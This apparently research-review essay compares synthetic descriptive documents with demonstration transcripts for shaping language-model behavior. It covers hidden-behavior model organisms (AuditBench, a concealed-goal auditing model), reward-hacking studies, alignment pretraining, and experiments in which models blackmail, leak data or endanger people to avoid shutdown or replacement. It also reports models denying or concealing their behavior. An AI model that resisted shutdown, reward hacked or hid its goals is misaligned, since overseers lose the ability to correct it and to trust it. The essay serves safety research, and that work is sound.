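Meinke and Evans conclude that descriptions influence a model less than demonstrations do. Their experiments support that conclusion when the two disagree, but every model in the comparison had seen the demonstrations, so there is no result for descriptions alone. In an invented example, two hundred descriptions of Pangolin might on their own raise German answers from 10% to 60%, a shift of 2.6 nats. The same descriptions might produce only a fraction of that shift in a model that had also seen Pangolin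 answer in English.

In another way, the comparison favored the descriptions. They named the items on the test, whereas the demonstrations covered other items and could affect the test only through generalization. For example, a description about hips was set against a demonstration about ears. If Meinke and Evans had included even one transcript in which the assistant refused to discuss a hip problem, it might have outweighed the descriptions of hips by a wider margin. In a fair comparison, both kinds of data would cover the same cases.

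### Three thousand chats or forty thousand documents

AuditBench trains separate models on demonstrations and descriptions, so the two don't compete within one model. Sheshadri and colleagues built it to test methods for discovering hidden behaviors, which required many models with known behaviors. Each model plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 with one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering the user, promoting itself, or becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on. The team trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on each behavior in both ways, with the same learning rate and batch size and a single pass through the data.

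For the demonstrations, they instructed a version of Claude Sonnet to act as PRISM-4 and exhibit the behavior, and had another model play a user over two turns. They added 3,000 ordinary chats to the resulting 3,000 transcripts so that the trained model would behave normally elsewhere, and computed the training loss only on the assistant's messages. For the descriptions, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a fictional account of researchers discovering the behavior in PRISM-4, along with about ten key facts. Claude 3.5 Haiku then expanded these into 40,000 documents.

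Sheshadri and colleagues did not vary the number of documents or demonstrations, so the ratio of 13 to one could be far from the exchange rate. If 20,000 documents would have worked as well, the ratio falls to 7 to one. If 300 demonstrations would have worked as well as 3,000, it rises to 133 to one. They also did not try to match the strength of the behavior between the two methods.

Both counts in the ratio are also hard to interpret. The user scenarios deliberately included borderline cases where the behavior should not appear, so some of the 3,000 transcripts don't demonstrate it, though they help teach the model where the behavior stops. The documents report evaluations of PRISM-4, and any that quoted its answers would be partly demonstrations. A small, cheap model wrote the documents from a summary, while a more capable one performed the behavior, and fewer documents might have had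 the same effect if they had been better written. Counting tokens instead of texts would also change the ratio.

Sheshadri and colleagues measured strength by running 50 scenarios per model, having another model score how clearly each response showed the behavior, and counting the share that scored at least 5 out of 10. All 56 models scored higher than the untrained Llama model. The published averages for each behavior combine models trained on transcripts with models trained on documents, so they don't show which method was stronger. The scenarios came from the same pipeline as the demonstrations, so models trained on transcripts faced conversations much like their training data, while models trained on documents had to show the behavior in a new format. Even if the transcript-trained models had scored higher, this resemblance would have accounted for part of their lead.

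A larger obstacle is that these measurements came after a later training stage, which gave every model another 1,000 demonstrations of its behavior, so even the models that began with documents had also learned from examples. In the trading-clerk experiment, 164 clear demonstrations raised the behavior by 43 points, so 1,000 could account for much of the behavior's strength in a supposedly document-trained model.

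### The documents on their own

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, report the missing measurement for four of the 14 behaviors: concern for animal welfare, undue optimism toward researchers at the AI company Anthropic, self-promotion, and writing code that only passes the given tests. They retrained models on the AuditBench documents and tested them before and after the later stage. For each of 200 requests, another model answered six yes-or-no questions about the response, such as whether the behavior changed the substance of the advice. The score is the percentage of answers that indicated the behavior.

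The researchers applied the documents in two ways. The usual method trains the finished chat model on them. Their alternative, grafting, trains the original pretrained model on the documents and then adds the resulting weight changes to the finished chat model. They also ran two variants of the later stage, one with good and bad examples and one with only good examples.

| Training | Llama 3.3 70B, usual method | Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | Qwen3-14B, usual method | Qwen3-14B, grafted |
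|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 27.2 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| Documents only | 74.6 | 42.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Then the later stage, good and bad examples | 63.9 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 53.7 |
| Then the later stage, good examples only | 79.8 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 73.1 |

Under the usual method, the documents raised the Llama model's score by 47 points before it saw any of the later demonstrations. The later stage then lowered the score by 11 points or raised it by 5, depending on the variant. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the view, that descriptions teach a model to talk about a behavior but rarely to produce it. It is compatible with a weaker form, that descriptions work but only in large numbers. Nutter and colleagues didn't train a model on the transcripts alone, so their results don't show whether 3,000 demonstrations, or 300, would also reach a score of 75.

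The grafted Llama model gives the view more support. Forty thousand documents added only 15 points, and the later stage with good examples added another 33. Nutter and colleagues suggest that training on transcripts that show the behavior may be especially helpful to grafted models. The comparison is rough because the later stage also included about 3,100 transcripts made for another purpose, and the model had already been trained on the documents. In the grafted Qwen model, the documents added more than the later stage did, 29 points compared with 20.

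These results also suggest that 40,000 documents don't have a single, fixed effect. In the Llama model, the effect was 47 points or 15, depending on which version of the model was trained on the documents. The effect also varied with the behavior. One of the six questions asked whether the response differed from what a typical assistant would have written. With the usual method and no later stage, the answer was yes for 93.5% of responses from the Llama model with undue optimism, but for only 63.5% from the one that wrote code to pass the tests. An exchange rate measured on one of these behaviors would probably be wrong for the other.

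Another AuditBench result bears on the difference between knowing about a behavior and performing it. When they released the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that, before the later stage, models trained on documents admitted to their hidden behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on transcripts. The instructions for writing the fictional account specified that PRISM-4 denies having the behavior. If the documents included those denials, the models trained on them had read that PRISM-4 conceals its behavior but still revealed their own about half the time.

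This test can't separate learned concealment from a lack of information about the behavior. The demonstrations may have taught concealment where the description failed to, since the model that acted out PRISM-4 for the transcripts was also instructed to deny everything. But a model trained on the transcripts was not trained on any statement of what its behavior is, so it may have less information to reveal.

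The view also has a counterexample in tasks where the description is a computer program. Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) found in *Programming by Backprop* that a single instruction could replace up to 100 worked examples, provided the model had also trained on other instructions paired with examples of carrying them out.

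## The view that descriptions can match or outdo demonstrations

The case for descriptions is that they can specify behavior for every possible input, as a program does, while demonstrations cover only the inputs they contain. Suppose that in every demonstration of Pangolin, a user asks a question in English about a library and Pangolin answers in German. These transcripts fit the rule "always answer in German", but they also fit "answer questions about libraries in German" and "answer in a language the user didn't use". The rules give different results for an English question about trains or a question asked in German. Ten thousand more library transcripts wouldn't help a model choose between them, but one sentence stating the rule, in a trade magazine for example, might.

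Demonstrations that fit several rules don't show which rule is intended. In an invented example, models are trained on transcripts that answer library questions in German. Half of them learn to answer everything in German, and the other half do so only for libraries. On questions about trains, their average stays at 50% however many library transcripts the developer adds. If descriptions can reach 80%, as on the earlier invented curves, no number of these demonstrations can match descriptions that score above 50%. On library questions, demonstrations approach 100% while descriptions stop at 80%, so no number of descriptions can match demonstrations that score above 80%. A researcher studying the same behavior with the same training data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which method falls short, depending on the test questions.

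The argument assumes that the model acts on the description when the new situation arises, which the previous section gives reason to doubt. It also assumes that nobody adds a demonstration that settles the question, as a single transcript about trains would, since it is inconsistent with the library rule. Descriptions should therefore help most where developers can't supply such a demonstration, either because they haven't foreseen the situation or because they can't stage it.

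### Choosing between rules that fit the same examples

The trading-clerk experiment tests this argument. Baines and colleagues trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents about clerks who follow the Charter and another on documents about clerks who maximize profit. They then trained both copies on the same ambiguous demonstrations. When the two rules later called for different crews, the first copy followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Since the demonstrations were the same, the documents must have caused the difference. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with the same fine-tuning can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on first.

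A few contrary examples undid most of this. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples, or 2%, with examples that clearly contradicted the documents. Charter choices fell from 90% to 13% in the first copy, and cheapest-crew choices fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The documents contained 190 million tokens, while the contrary examples contained between 45,000 and 180,000, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. But in conversation, the first copy still recited the Charter and claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as before.

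Baines and colleagues also tested two Charter rules that no demonstration covered, a weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break in favor of crews with more deferrals. All the examples now clearly followed the other five rules that can decide which crew gets a voyage, and models learned those five fully with or without the Charter documents. On the two missing rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, about what a random pick among five crews would give. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the documents raised the figure from 26% to 37%.

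The documents had a real advantage here, because more demonstrations of the other five rules could hardly have taught the missing two. Still, 53% is far below what demonstrations achieved on the rules they covered. Some of the gain came from worked examples in the documents. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples of the two missing rules with the same amount of plain description, the gain was, in their words, "reduced by a factor of 0.73" in GLM and 0.35 in Gemma. This wording could mean that GLM either kept or lost about three-quarters of its 34-point gain.

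In a second setting, demonstrations weakened the rules they left out. Documents described a fictional programming language, Python 4, with eight unusual rules. The demonstrations were 256 to 1,024 chats, most of them containing Python 4 solutions, and they used only four of the rules. Training on the chats made models of every size follow those four rules more often and the other four less often. One possible reason is that many programs without a feature are weak evidence that the feature doesn't belong in the language. Demonstrations that omit a case may then be evidence against the description, whereas under the underspecification argument they are neutral.

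### Anthropic's training against blackmail

In fictional test scenarios, some of Anthropic's Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has used both descriptions and demonstrations to address this failure. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several remedies using honeypots, which are staged opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

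They attribute the failure to a gap in the demonstrations. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the assistant had no tools. They suggest that when the model had tools and faced a dramatic scenario, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in stories. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

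The table gives their main results. The chat experiments started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4 and used the average of the three tests. The document experiment started from a pretrained model, added a small set of general chats after the documents, and used only the blackmail test.

| Training data | Tokens | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats in which the assistant passes up a honeypot | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
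| The same kind of chats, with more ethical reasoning | 29 million | 22% | about 3% |
| A larger set of those chats | 85 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Chats in which the assistant gives ethical advice | 3 million | 22% | about 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with some stories | over 300 million | over 60% | 25% |

Training on the plainest demonstrations, about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined an opportunity much like those in the tests, removed only a third of the misbehavior. For the stronger version, Kutasov and colleagues told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about ethics, then deleted that instruction before training. The assistant still declined, but it more often explained its decision in terms of its values. Training on these responses cut the rate of misbehavior to 3%.

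In the advice chats, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant counsels them. Three million tokens of these chats matched 85 million tokens of honeypot chats, which Kutasov and colleagues call a 28-fold gain in efficiency. Both datasets consist of chats, so this figure compares demonstrations of good advice with demonstrations of good conduct in the tested situation, rather than descriptions with demonstrations. Training on the advice chats acts on the assistant's own replies, and the data contain no third-person account of what Claude does, although advice is arguably partly description because it explains what a person in a dilemma should do.

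The ratio of 28 is also imprecise because both results are close to zero. *Teaching Claude Why* gives the rate after advice training as zero in one place and implies about 1% in another, and its error bars are too wide to distinguish 1% from 2%. If the true rate were 2%, matching it would take roughly 50 million tokens of honeypot chats, assuming the rate falls steadily with the logarithm of the number of tokens, and the ratio would drop to 17.

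Data quality mattered at least as much as quantity. Most of the advice dataset's effect came from a last step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, training on the advice left misbehavior at 19%, barely below the starting point. Descriptions would look many times more valuable when compared with the unrevised transcripts than with the revised ones.

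Training on the honeypot chats also generalized poorly, lowering the rate of misbehavior in tests that resembled the chats but not in a separate audit covering many kinds of misbehavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar honeypots, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the first half of the underspecification argument. But the remedy in this comparison was a different set of chats, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result in the audit. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, also found that the effects of training on conduct can spread beyond its original subjects. A model they rewarded for beneficial behavior in realistic scenarios improved on dozens of benchmarks.

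The evidence for descriptions comes from training on documents, where the blackmail rate kept falling as the corpus grew to 350 million tokens. The best mixture of constitutional documents and fictional stories cut the rate from 65% to 19%. The documents were not aimed at blackmail and did not resemble the tests, so the model had to generalize far beyond them. The benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning on harmless behavior.

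Kutasov and colleagues did not train the same starting model on demonstrations and give it the same test, so the document and demonstration results come from different models, tests and starting rates and can't be compared directly. The best document mixture reduced the odds of blackmail by a factor of 8. The 29 million tokens of well-reasoned honeypot chats reduced the odds of misbehavior by a factor of 9, and the 30 million tokens of plain ones by only 1.6. Per token, the documents look much weaker than the well-reasoned chats but competitive with the plain ones.

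In one comparison, Kutasov and colleagues held the content fixed by turning their documents into chats in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with a lightly reworded version of the text. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the chats did, but the gap was smaller on open-ended questions. Like the test with false facts in *Believe It or Not*, this mostly compares two formats for descriptions. They conclude that teaching principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that doing both works best. However, much of their evidence for the importance of principles comes from demonstrations that include reasons.

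### Documents about reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported a test with purer descriptions in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, such as rewriting the program that checks one's answers. The researchers generated one set of documents describing Claude as always reward hacking when it can, and another describing it as never doing so. Both sets discussed the behavior without showing it.

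The first set had 149.9 million tokens and the second had 92.3 million, and each model trained on one of them for three passes. Both sets used words about AI and reward hacking at similar rates, so if the models moved in opposite directions, the cause was probably what the documents claimed about Claude, not their vocabulary.

The largest model in the main series reward hacked on 4.7% of test tasks before this training. The rate rose to 9.1% after training on documents that said Claude always reward hacks, and fell to 3.5% after training on documents that said it never does. In a separate Haiku model, a smaller version of Claude, the rate started at 4.1% and rose to 7.2% with the first set of documents or fell to 2.9% with the second. Two of the smaller models in the main series each did not respond to one of the sets.

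The increases are about 0.7 and 0.6 nats, close to the 0.58 nats that Meinke and Evans found when descriptions competed with demonstrations about refusals. Hu and colleagues had no competing demonstrations in their training data, although their test prompts included examples of an assistant behaving well. A model trained on 150 million tokens saying Claude *always* reward hacks still reward hacked less than a tenth of the time. Training on the opposite claim, that Claude never reward hacks, could not have brought the measured rate to zero, because the loose grading criteria counted some harmless answers as reward hacking.

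More documents of the same kind might not have helped. Hu and colleagues tested the models at intervals during training, and most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, where the rate of reward hacking peaked. This may mean that the descriptions had already had their full effect, but they suspect that the learning-rate schedule may explain the peak. Separate runs with different numbers of documents would be needed to tell.

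The effect on more serious conduct was even smaller in absolute terms. After a short training stage that taught the Haiku model only to format its answers, the model tried to overwrite the tests for a programming task in 0.09% of cases, up from 0.02%. More realistic training afterwards removed that increase, though milder effects sometimes remained. Hu and colleagues did not train any model on demonstrations of reward hacking, so their results do not establish how many descriptions equal one demonstration.

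### Billions of tokens in pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used far more descriptive text and got a much larger effect. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. Some models also received 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems, about 1% more text. These documents described an AI in a high-stakes situation making either the safe choice or a harmful one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid a shutdown.

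Each of the test's 4,174 questions offered the same kind of choice between a safe and a harmful option. Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match 2,671 of the questions and held out the other 1,503. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the harmful option.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 44.7% | 39.6% |
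| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Documents about harmful AIs, added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Documents about safe AIs, added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Documents about harmful AIs, added only at the end | 73.5% | 67.9% |
| Documents about safe AIs, added only at the end | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Documents about safe AIs worked almost equally well on the held-out questions, as the underspecification argument would predict. The models in the last two rows saw only 500 million synthetic tokens, less than a tenth as many as the others, yet changed more, which complicates any estimate of a single document's effect. The effect depended on when in training the documents came, so a dose-response curve that ignores timing could make documents appear less effective as their number grows.

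In the next stage, every model trained on the same 2.15 million conversations, including 150,000 safety examples, and then on pairs of better and worse answers. This reduced harmful choices only from 45% to 35% in the model without synthetic documents, while the model that had seen documents about safe AIs throughout pretraining finished at 13%. But the safety examples mostly taught models to handle dangerous requests and toxic language, and the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power, so the result doesn't establish that documents outdid 150,000 demonstrations. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch complicates the comparison. They had no set of demonstrations for the tested behavior.

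The test also suited descriptions, because the model only had to choose an option in a written scenario after training on documents describing what AIs choose in similar situations. It didn't have to recognize an opportunity for harm in the middle of a long task or act on one. According to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such effects tended to disappear during later reasoning training, and it found no clear improvements on more realistic tests of chats and autonomous tasks.

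### Whether a story is a description

The evidence for descriptions depends heavily on whether stories count as descriptions or demonstrations. A story about an AI that accepts its own shutdown is a third-person text, like a news report, and the assistant being trained doesn't speak in it. But the story also shows the behavior, as a demonstration does, sometimes including the AI's exact words. *Teaching Claude Why* contrasts stories with demonstration data in its introduction, but later explains that they can demonstrate both an AI's actions and the reasons for them.

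The fall in blackmail from 65% to 19% came from descriptions alone only if stories count as descriptions and the other documents contained no quoted conversations, which the writing instructions allowed. If stories count as demonstrations, the fall came from a mixture of the two. Kutasov and colleagues found that adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to their other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. If those factors applied to the mixture that reached 19%, the documents without stories would have left blackmail between 25% and 57%, and at 57% the descriptions would have achieved little by themselves.

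The same choice affects how to interpret Tice and colleagues' main result, because their documents describe what particular AIs did in particular situations. If such accounts count as demonstrations, the drop from 45% to 9% is little evidence about descriptions. Hu and colleagues' documents would still count as descriptions, though their effect was much smaller. So would the purely descriptive Charter documents, which moved Gemma 3 12B from 22% to 37%.

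Stories don't always work, either. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction with admirable AI characters, and both did worse than the documents about specific high-stakes choices. One collection inserted a steadfast AI companion into public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*. Its stories averaged about 169,000 tokens, while the 12,000 stories Kutasov and colleagues used averaged about 2,500, so the AI's conduct may have made up only a small part of the novels. The novels also involved none of the dilemmas in the test, but that can't fully explain the result, because the stories that reduced blackmail weren't about blackmail and many concerned ordinary difficult conversations. The two studies also used very different models, and Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which features of a story matter.

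A researcher could classify the passages in a story, rather than the whole story, by what each trains the model to write. A passage that includes the text of an honest email from an AI to its engineer demonstrates honesty, while one that only says the AI was honest describes it. An inner monologue is harder to classify because it may resemble the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Counting the tokens of each kind would at least show how much of a story's effect could come from demonstrations.

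## The view that the two work best together

Demonstrations often leave open which rule a model should learn, and descriptions can state the rule without getting the model to follow it. If each kind of data supplies what the other lacks, a mixture should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Li and colleagues argue for this view in *Model Spec Midtraining*, saying that documents teach a model what its developers want and why, and demonstrations then teach it to act accordingly. The opposing view is that the two are substitutes, so once either has established the behavior, the other adds almost nothing.

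### How a mixture could exceed its parts

Descriptions could determine which rule a model learns from demonstrations. In the earlier invented example, models trained on library transcripts averaged 50% on questions about trains, because only half of them learned the broad rule. Suppose models trained on descriptions alone average 22%. Bliss independence then predicts 61% for the two together. But if the descriptions make clear which rule the transcripts illustrate, nearly every model might learn the broad one, and the mixture could reach 95%.

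Demonstrations could also teach a model to act on what it has read. The 22% estimate was based on the assumption that a model followed Pangolin's description only 40% of the time after recalling and applying it. Transcripts of *other* chatbots behaving as their descriptions specify might raise that 40% to 90%, which would increase German answers from 22% to 50%, even though the transcripts contain no German. In the programming experiment by Cook and colleagues, which worked roughly like this, an instruction replaced worked examples only in models that had trained on other instructions paired with examples.

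A third possibility is that demonstrations make descriptions more credible. A web page about Pangolin might be wrong, but if transcripts confirm its claim that Pangolin answers in German, training might also give more weight to its claim that Pangolin never discusses the weather. Combining the two would then improve behavior that no transcript shows.

All of this assumes that demonstrations leave something for descriptions to add. If both kinds of data only strengthen a single tendency to answer in German, descriptions add less as the number of demonstrations grows. On the earlier invented curves, 3,000 descriptions alone produce German answers 27% of the time, but adding them to 1,200 demonstrations raises the rate only from 80% to 81%.

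### The four-cell test

To tell these views apart, a researcher needs at least four models: one trained on neither kind of data, one on descriptions, one on demonstrations and one on both. Without all four, a mixture that beats one ingredient may owe its whole lead to the other. The simplest measure is

surplus = both − descriptions − demonstrations + neither

A positive surplus means the mixture of descriptions and demonstrations has a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Baines and colleagues use this formula, though the prediction could instead be calculated using Bliss independence or log-odds.

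Their trading-clerk experiment contains such a test. The earlier comparison counted only the clear examples as demonstrations, because every model in it had seen the ambiguous ones. But Baines and colleagues also tested their models before showing them any example assignments, so the 8,192 ambiguous examples can count as demonstrations here. These examples fit both rules, so any extra Charter choices they produce in a model that has read the documents would be evidence of rule selection. The table gives Charter choices as a share of the answers the researchers' software could read.

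| Model and documents | Neither | Documents | Ambiguous examples | Both | Simple addition predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens | 37% | 45% | 37% | 90% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens | 34% | 43% | 44% | 75% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens | 35% | 40% | 22% | 65% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens, no worked examples | 35% | 40% | 22% | 37% | 27% |

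The GLM result is the clearest case of superadditivity in this literature. The examples alone had no effect on the Charter rate and the documents alone had little, but together they doubled it.

The surplus of 10 points in the last row, the only one with purely descriptive documents, is misleading because the mixture did slightly worse than the documents alone. The surplus appears only because the ambiguous examples pushed the model without documents much further toward the cheapest crew. Whether the two methods complement each other in this setting may therefore depend on the worked examples in the other rows' documents, which are themselves a kind of demonstration.

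The figures for models that had seen no examples are also unreliable, because most answers that GLM and the smaller Gemma gave without documents were unreadable. If unreadable answers count as failures, GLM still has a surplus of 36 points, but the surplus falls to 10 and 12 points in the two Gemma models with ordinary documents, and the purely descriptive result becomes a shortfall of 16 points. Each cell is a single training run.

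Each rule of Python 4, the fictional programming language, has its own test. The table shows how often models used three of the rules. The documents contained 56 million tokens for Gemma 4 31B and 200 million for GLM, and the demonstrations were 256 chats.

| Rule | Model | Neither | Documents | Demonstrations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count list positions from one | GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
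| Count list positions from one | Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 96% | 80% | 87% |
| Return results through an extra argument | GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| State how much memory a value needs | GLM-4.5-Air | 0% | 31% | 18% | 62% |
| State how much memory a value needs | Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 31% | 18% | 78% |

For counting from one, descriptions and demonstrations can fully replace each other in GLM, at least at these doses. Either alone brings the model to 100%, so the scores couldn't show any added benefit from combining them. In Gemma, the mixture scored between descriptions alone and demonstrations alone.

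The memory rule is different because both models did much better than simple addition (49%) or Bliss independence (44%) predicts. The contrast grew with 1,024 demonstrations. Demonstrations alone gave only 7% in Gemma and 9% in GLM, while the mixtures gave 85% and 66%.

One explanation is that the demonstrations taught only a limited version of the rule. With 256 chats and no documents, a smaller Gemma model also scored exactly 18%, which suggests that all three models had learned to answer the same few kinds of question. The documents may have supplied the general rule. They also quoted Python 4 code, so this is another case where the documents mixed with the demonstrations were partly demonstrations themselves.

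### Cheese and values

Li and colleagues designed an experiment to show that descriptions can determine which rule a model learns from demonstrations. They wrote two specifications of an assistant's values that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie because it valued affordable things in one specification and because it liked American culture in the other. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each specification, then trained both copies on identical chats in which an assistant expressed the cheese preferences.

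The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the other favored pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents might have determined what each copy learned from the chats, or they might have produced these preferences on their own. Li and colleagues report that, over four training runs, documents and chats together generalized better than documents alone, which is a weaker result than superadditivity.

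Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, and only Granite had a clear surplus for both values. On a scale from 0 to 1, the largest surplus for affordability was 0.20, in Mistral Nemo, which had none for America. The largest for America was 0.16, in Llama, which had none for affordability. In Llama and OLMo, training on the affordability documents and then the cheese chats did no better than training on the chats alone.

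A positive surplus did not always mean that the mixture worked best. In OLMo, the surplus was clearly positive at 0.09, yet the model trained on the America documents gave more pro-American answers without the cheese chats than with them. The chats must therefore have lowered pro-American answers by more than 0.09 in the model without documents, and by a smaller amount in the model with them. The surplus was positive because the documents reduced the harm done by the chats.

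### Agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues' main experiment concerned agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an autonomous agent acts unethically to protect itself or its goals. In the tests, the model manages email for a company, learns that it may soon be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this, for example by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger.

The documents discussed a specification about self-preservation, which explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations without tools in which the assistant followed the specification. They came in two versions, with and without the assistant's written reasoning before each answer.

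In Qwen2.5-32B, the misalignment rate was 68% with neither kind of data, 48% after demonstrations with reasoning, and 5% after documents and demonstrations. In Qwen3-32B, the corresponding rates were 54%, 14% and 7%. According to Li and colleagues, neither documents nor demonstrations alone came close to the combined result.

Whether that makes the mixture superadditive depends on how much misalignment the documents leave when used alone. The last three columns of the table show how much they would have to leave for the mixture to beat each prediction. The table includes a second set of measurements from Baines and colleagues, who retested the released models.

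| Model, and who measured it | Neither | Demonstrations | Both | Simple addition | Bliss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Li and colleagues | 68% | 48% | 5% | over 25% | over 7% | over 11% |
| Qwen2.5, Baines and colleagues | 67% | 48% | 3% | over 23% | over 5% | over 7% |
| Qwen3, Li and colleagues | 54% | 14% | 7% | over 47% | over 27% | over 35% |
| Qwen3, Baines and colleagues | 51% | 14% | 11% | over 48% | over 39% | over 43% |

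For Qwen2.5, if the documents alone came nowhere near 5%, the mixture would easily meet the Bliss standard and probably the log-odds standard. For Qwen3, the mixture is superadditive only if the documents did very little alone. In the second set of measurements, the documents also improved on demonstrations by just 3 points.

The demonstrations with reasoning may already have contained much of what the documents taught, as the well-reasoned chats in *Teaching Claude Why* did. Another result from Li and colleagues supports this: in both models, documents followed by demonstrations without reasoning worked better than demonstrations with reasoning and no documents. The explanation for the behavior can apparently come from either the documents or the written reasoning, so the two are partial substitutes, even if documents and demonstrations without reasoning are complements.

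### How many demonstrations the documents saved

Li and colleagues also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, with and without 41 million tokens of documents. This is the closest thing to a measurement of how documents change the number of demonstrations needed for a safety-relevant behavior. Models trained with the documents did better at every number of demonstrations. In Qwen2.5, they matched models trained without documents using about a fortieth as many demonstrations. In Qwen3, they needed about a sixtieth as many when the demonstrations lacked reasoning and a tenth as many when they included it. With reasoning, misalignment in Qwen3 was near zero at the largest numbers of demonstrations, with or without documents. Each result comes from a single training run.

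These multiples can apply only to the low end of the range. The largest dose was 64 times the smallest, so a 40-fold saving can be observed only when the mixture contains between 1,250 and 2,000 demonstrations, and a 60-fold saving only when it contains between 1,250 and 1,333.

The curves are therefore compatible with two very different accounts. If a model trained on documents and 1,250 demonstrations matches one trained on 50,000 demonstrations, the documents might multiply the value of every demonstration by 40, which would be strongly superadditive. Or they might be equivalent to a fixed 48,750 demonstrations, as Loewe additivity assumes. In that case, a model trained on documents and 10,000 demonstrations would match one trained on 58,750, and the ratio would fall from 40 to about 6.

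Training on documents alone would show whether the mixture is Loewe additive or superadditive. If the documents are worth 48,750 demonstrations, removing the last 1,250 demonstrations should hardly matter, so documents alone should do almost as well as the smallest mixture. If they do much worse, Loewe additivity fails and the mixture is superadditive. Li and colleagues remark that documents alone fell far short of the mixture, which suggests superadditivity, but they were describing their main experiment, for which the released demonstration set had about 10,000 examples.

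The saving also implies that surprisingly few tokens of description can replace one demonstration. Dividing 41 million tokens by the 48,750 demonstrations saved gives about 840 tokens each, and the 60-fold figure gives about 560. Both are less than the length of one document in the trading-clerk experiment, where matching one clear demonstration took about 76 documents. But that experiment compared documents and clear demonstrations given separately, while here the model received both documents and demonstrations of the same behavior. If the two kinds of data are complements, replacing a demonstration should take far fewer description tokens when the model receives both.

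The documents' benefit also depended on what the demonstrations showed. Baines and colleagues replaced some of the demonstrations with responses that violated the specification. In Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of them raised misalignment from 6% to 31% with the documents and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents' benefit stayed about the same in percentage points but fell from a factor of 12 to a factor of 4 in odds. When 20% of the demonstrations were replaced, misalignment with the documents returned to 67%, the rate before either kind of training.

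The original paper had reported more resistance to such examples. In one of its charts, the mixture starts at about 50% misalignment, which left little room for an increase. The starting point is between 3% and 6% in another chart, the released model and the retrained one.

### Practicing some errors and only reading about others

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of data to create a model with a concealed goal. Their documents described 52 errors in reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during training. One fictional error was giving recipes a higher score if they contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these errors but held out five. To exploit one of those five, the model would have to combine what it had read with a habit it had learned from other cases.

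Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. For the second stage they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. The preferred responses exploited more of the errors. They then tested the model on five practiced errors and the five held-out ones, with 100 prompts for each.

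DPO made the model exploit both the practiced and the held-out errors more often than the documents alone had. When the researchers instead trained on only the better responses, as ordinary demonstrations, the model exploited the practiced errors more often than before but the held-out ones less often. They suspect that their filter missed some examples where the response could have exploited a held-out error but didn't. Ordinary training on those examples would teach the model not to exploit such errors, but DPO wouldn't, because the worse response in each pair usually didn't exploit them either.

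This is consistent with the decline of undemonstrated Python 4 rules, and it shows that adding demonstrations of related behavior can leave a model worse than training on descriptions alone. The replication did not include a model trained on demonstrations without documents. Such a model would probably make the held-out errors about as often as an untrained model, because it would not have been trained on documents or demonstrations of them. If so, the mixture was superadditive for held-out errors with DPO and subadditive with ordinary demonstrations.

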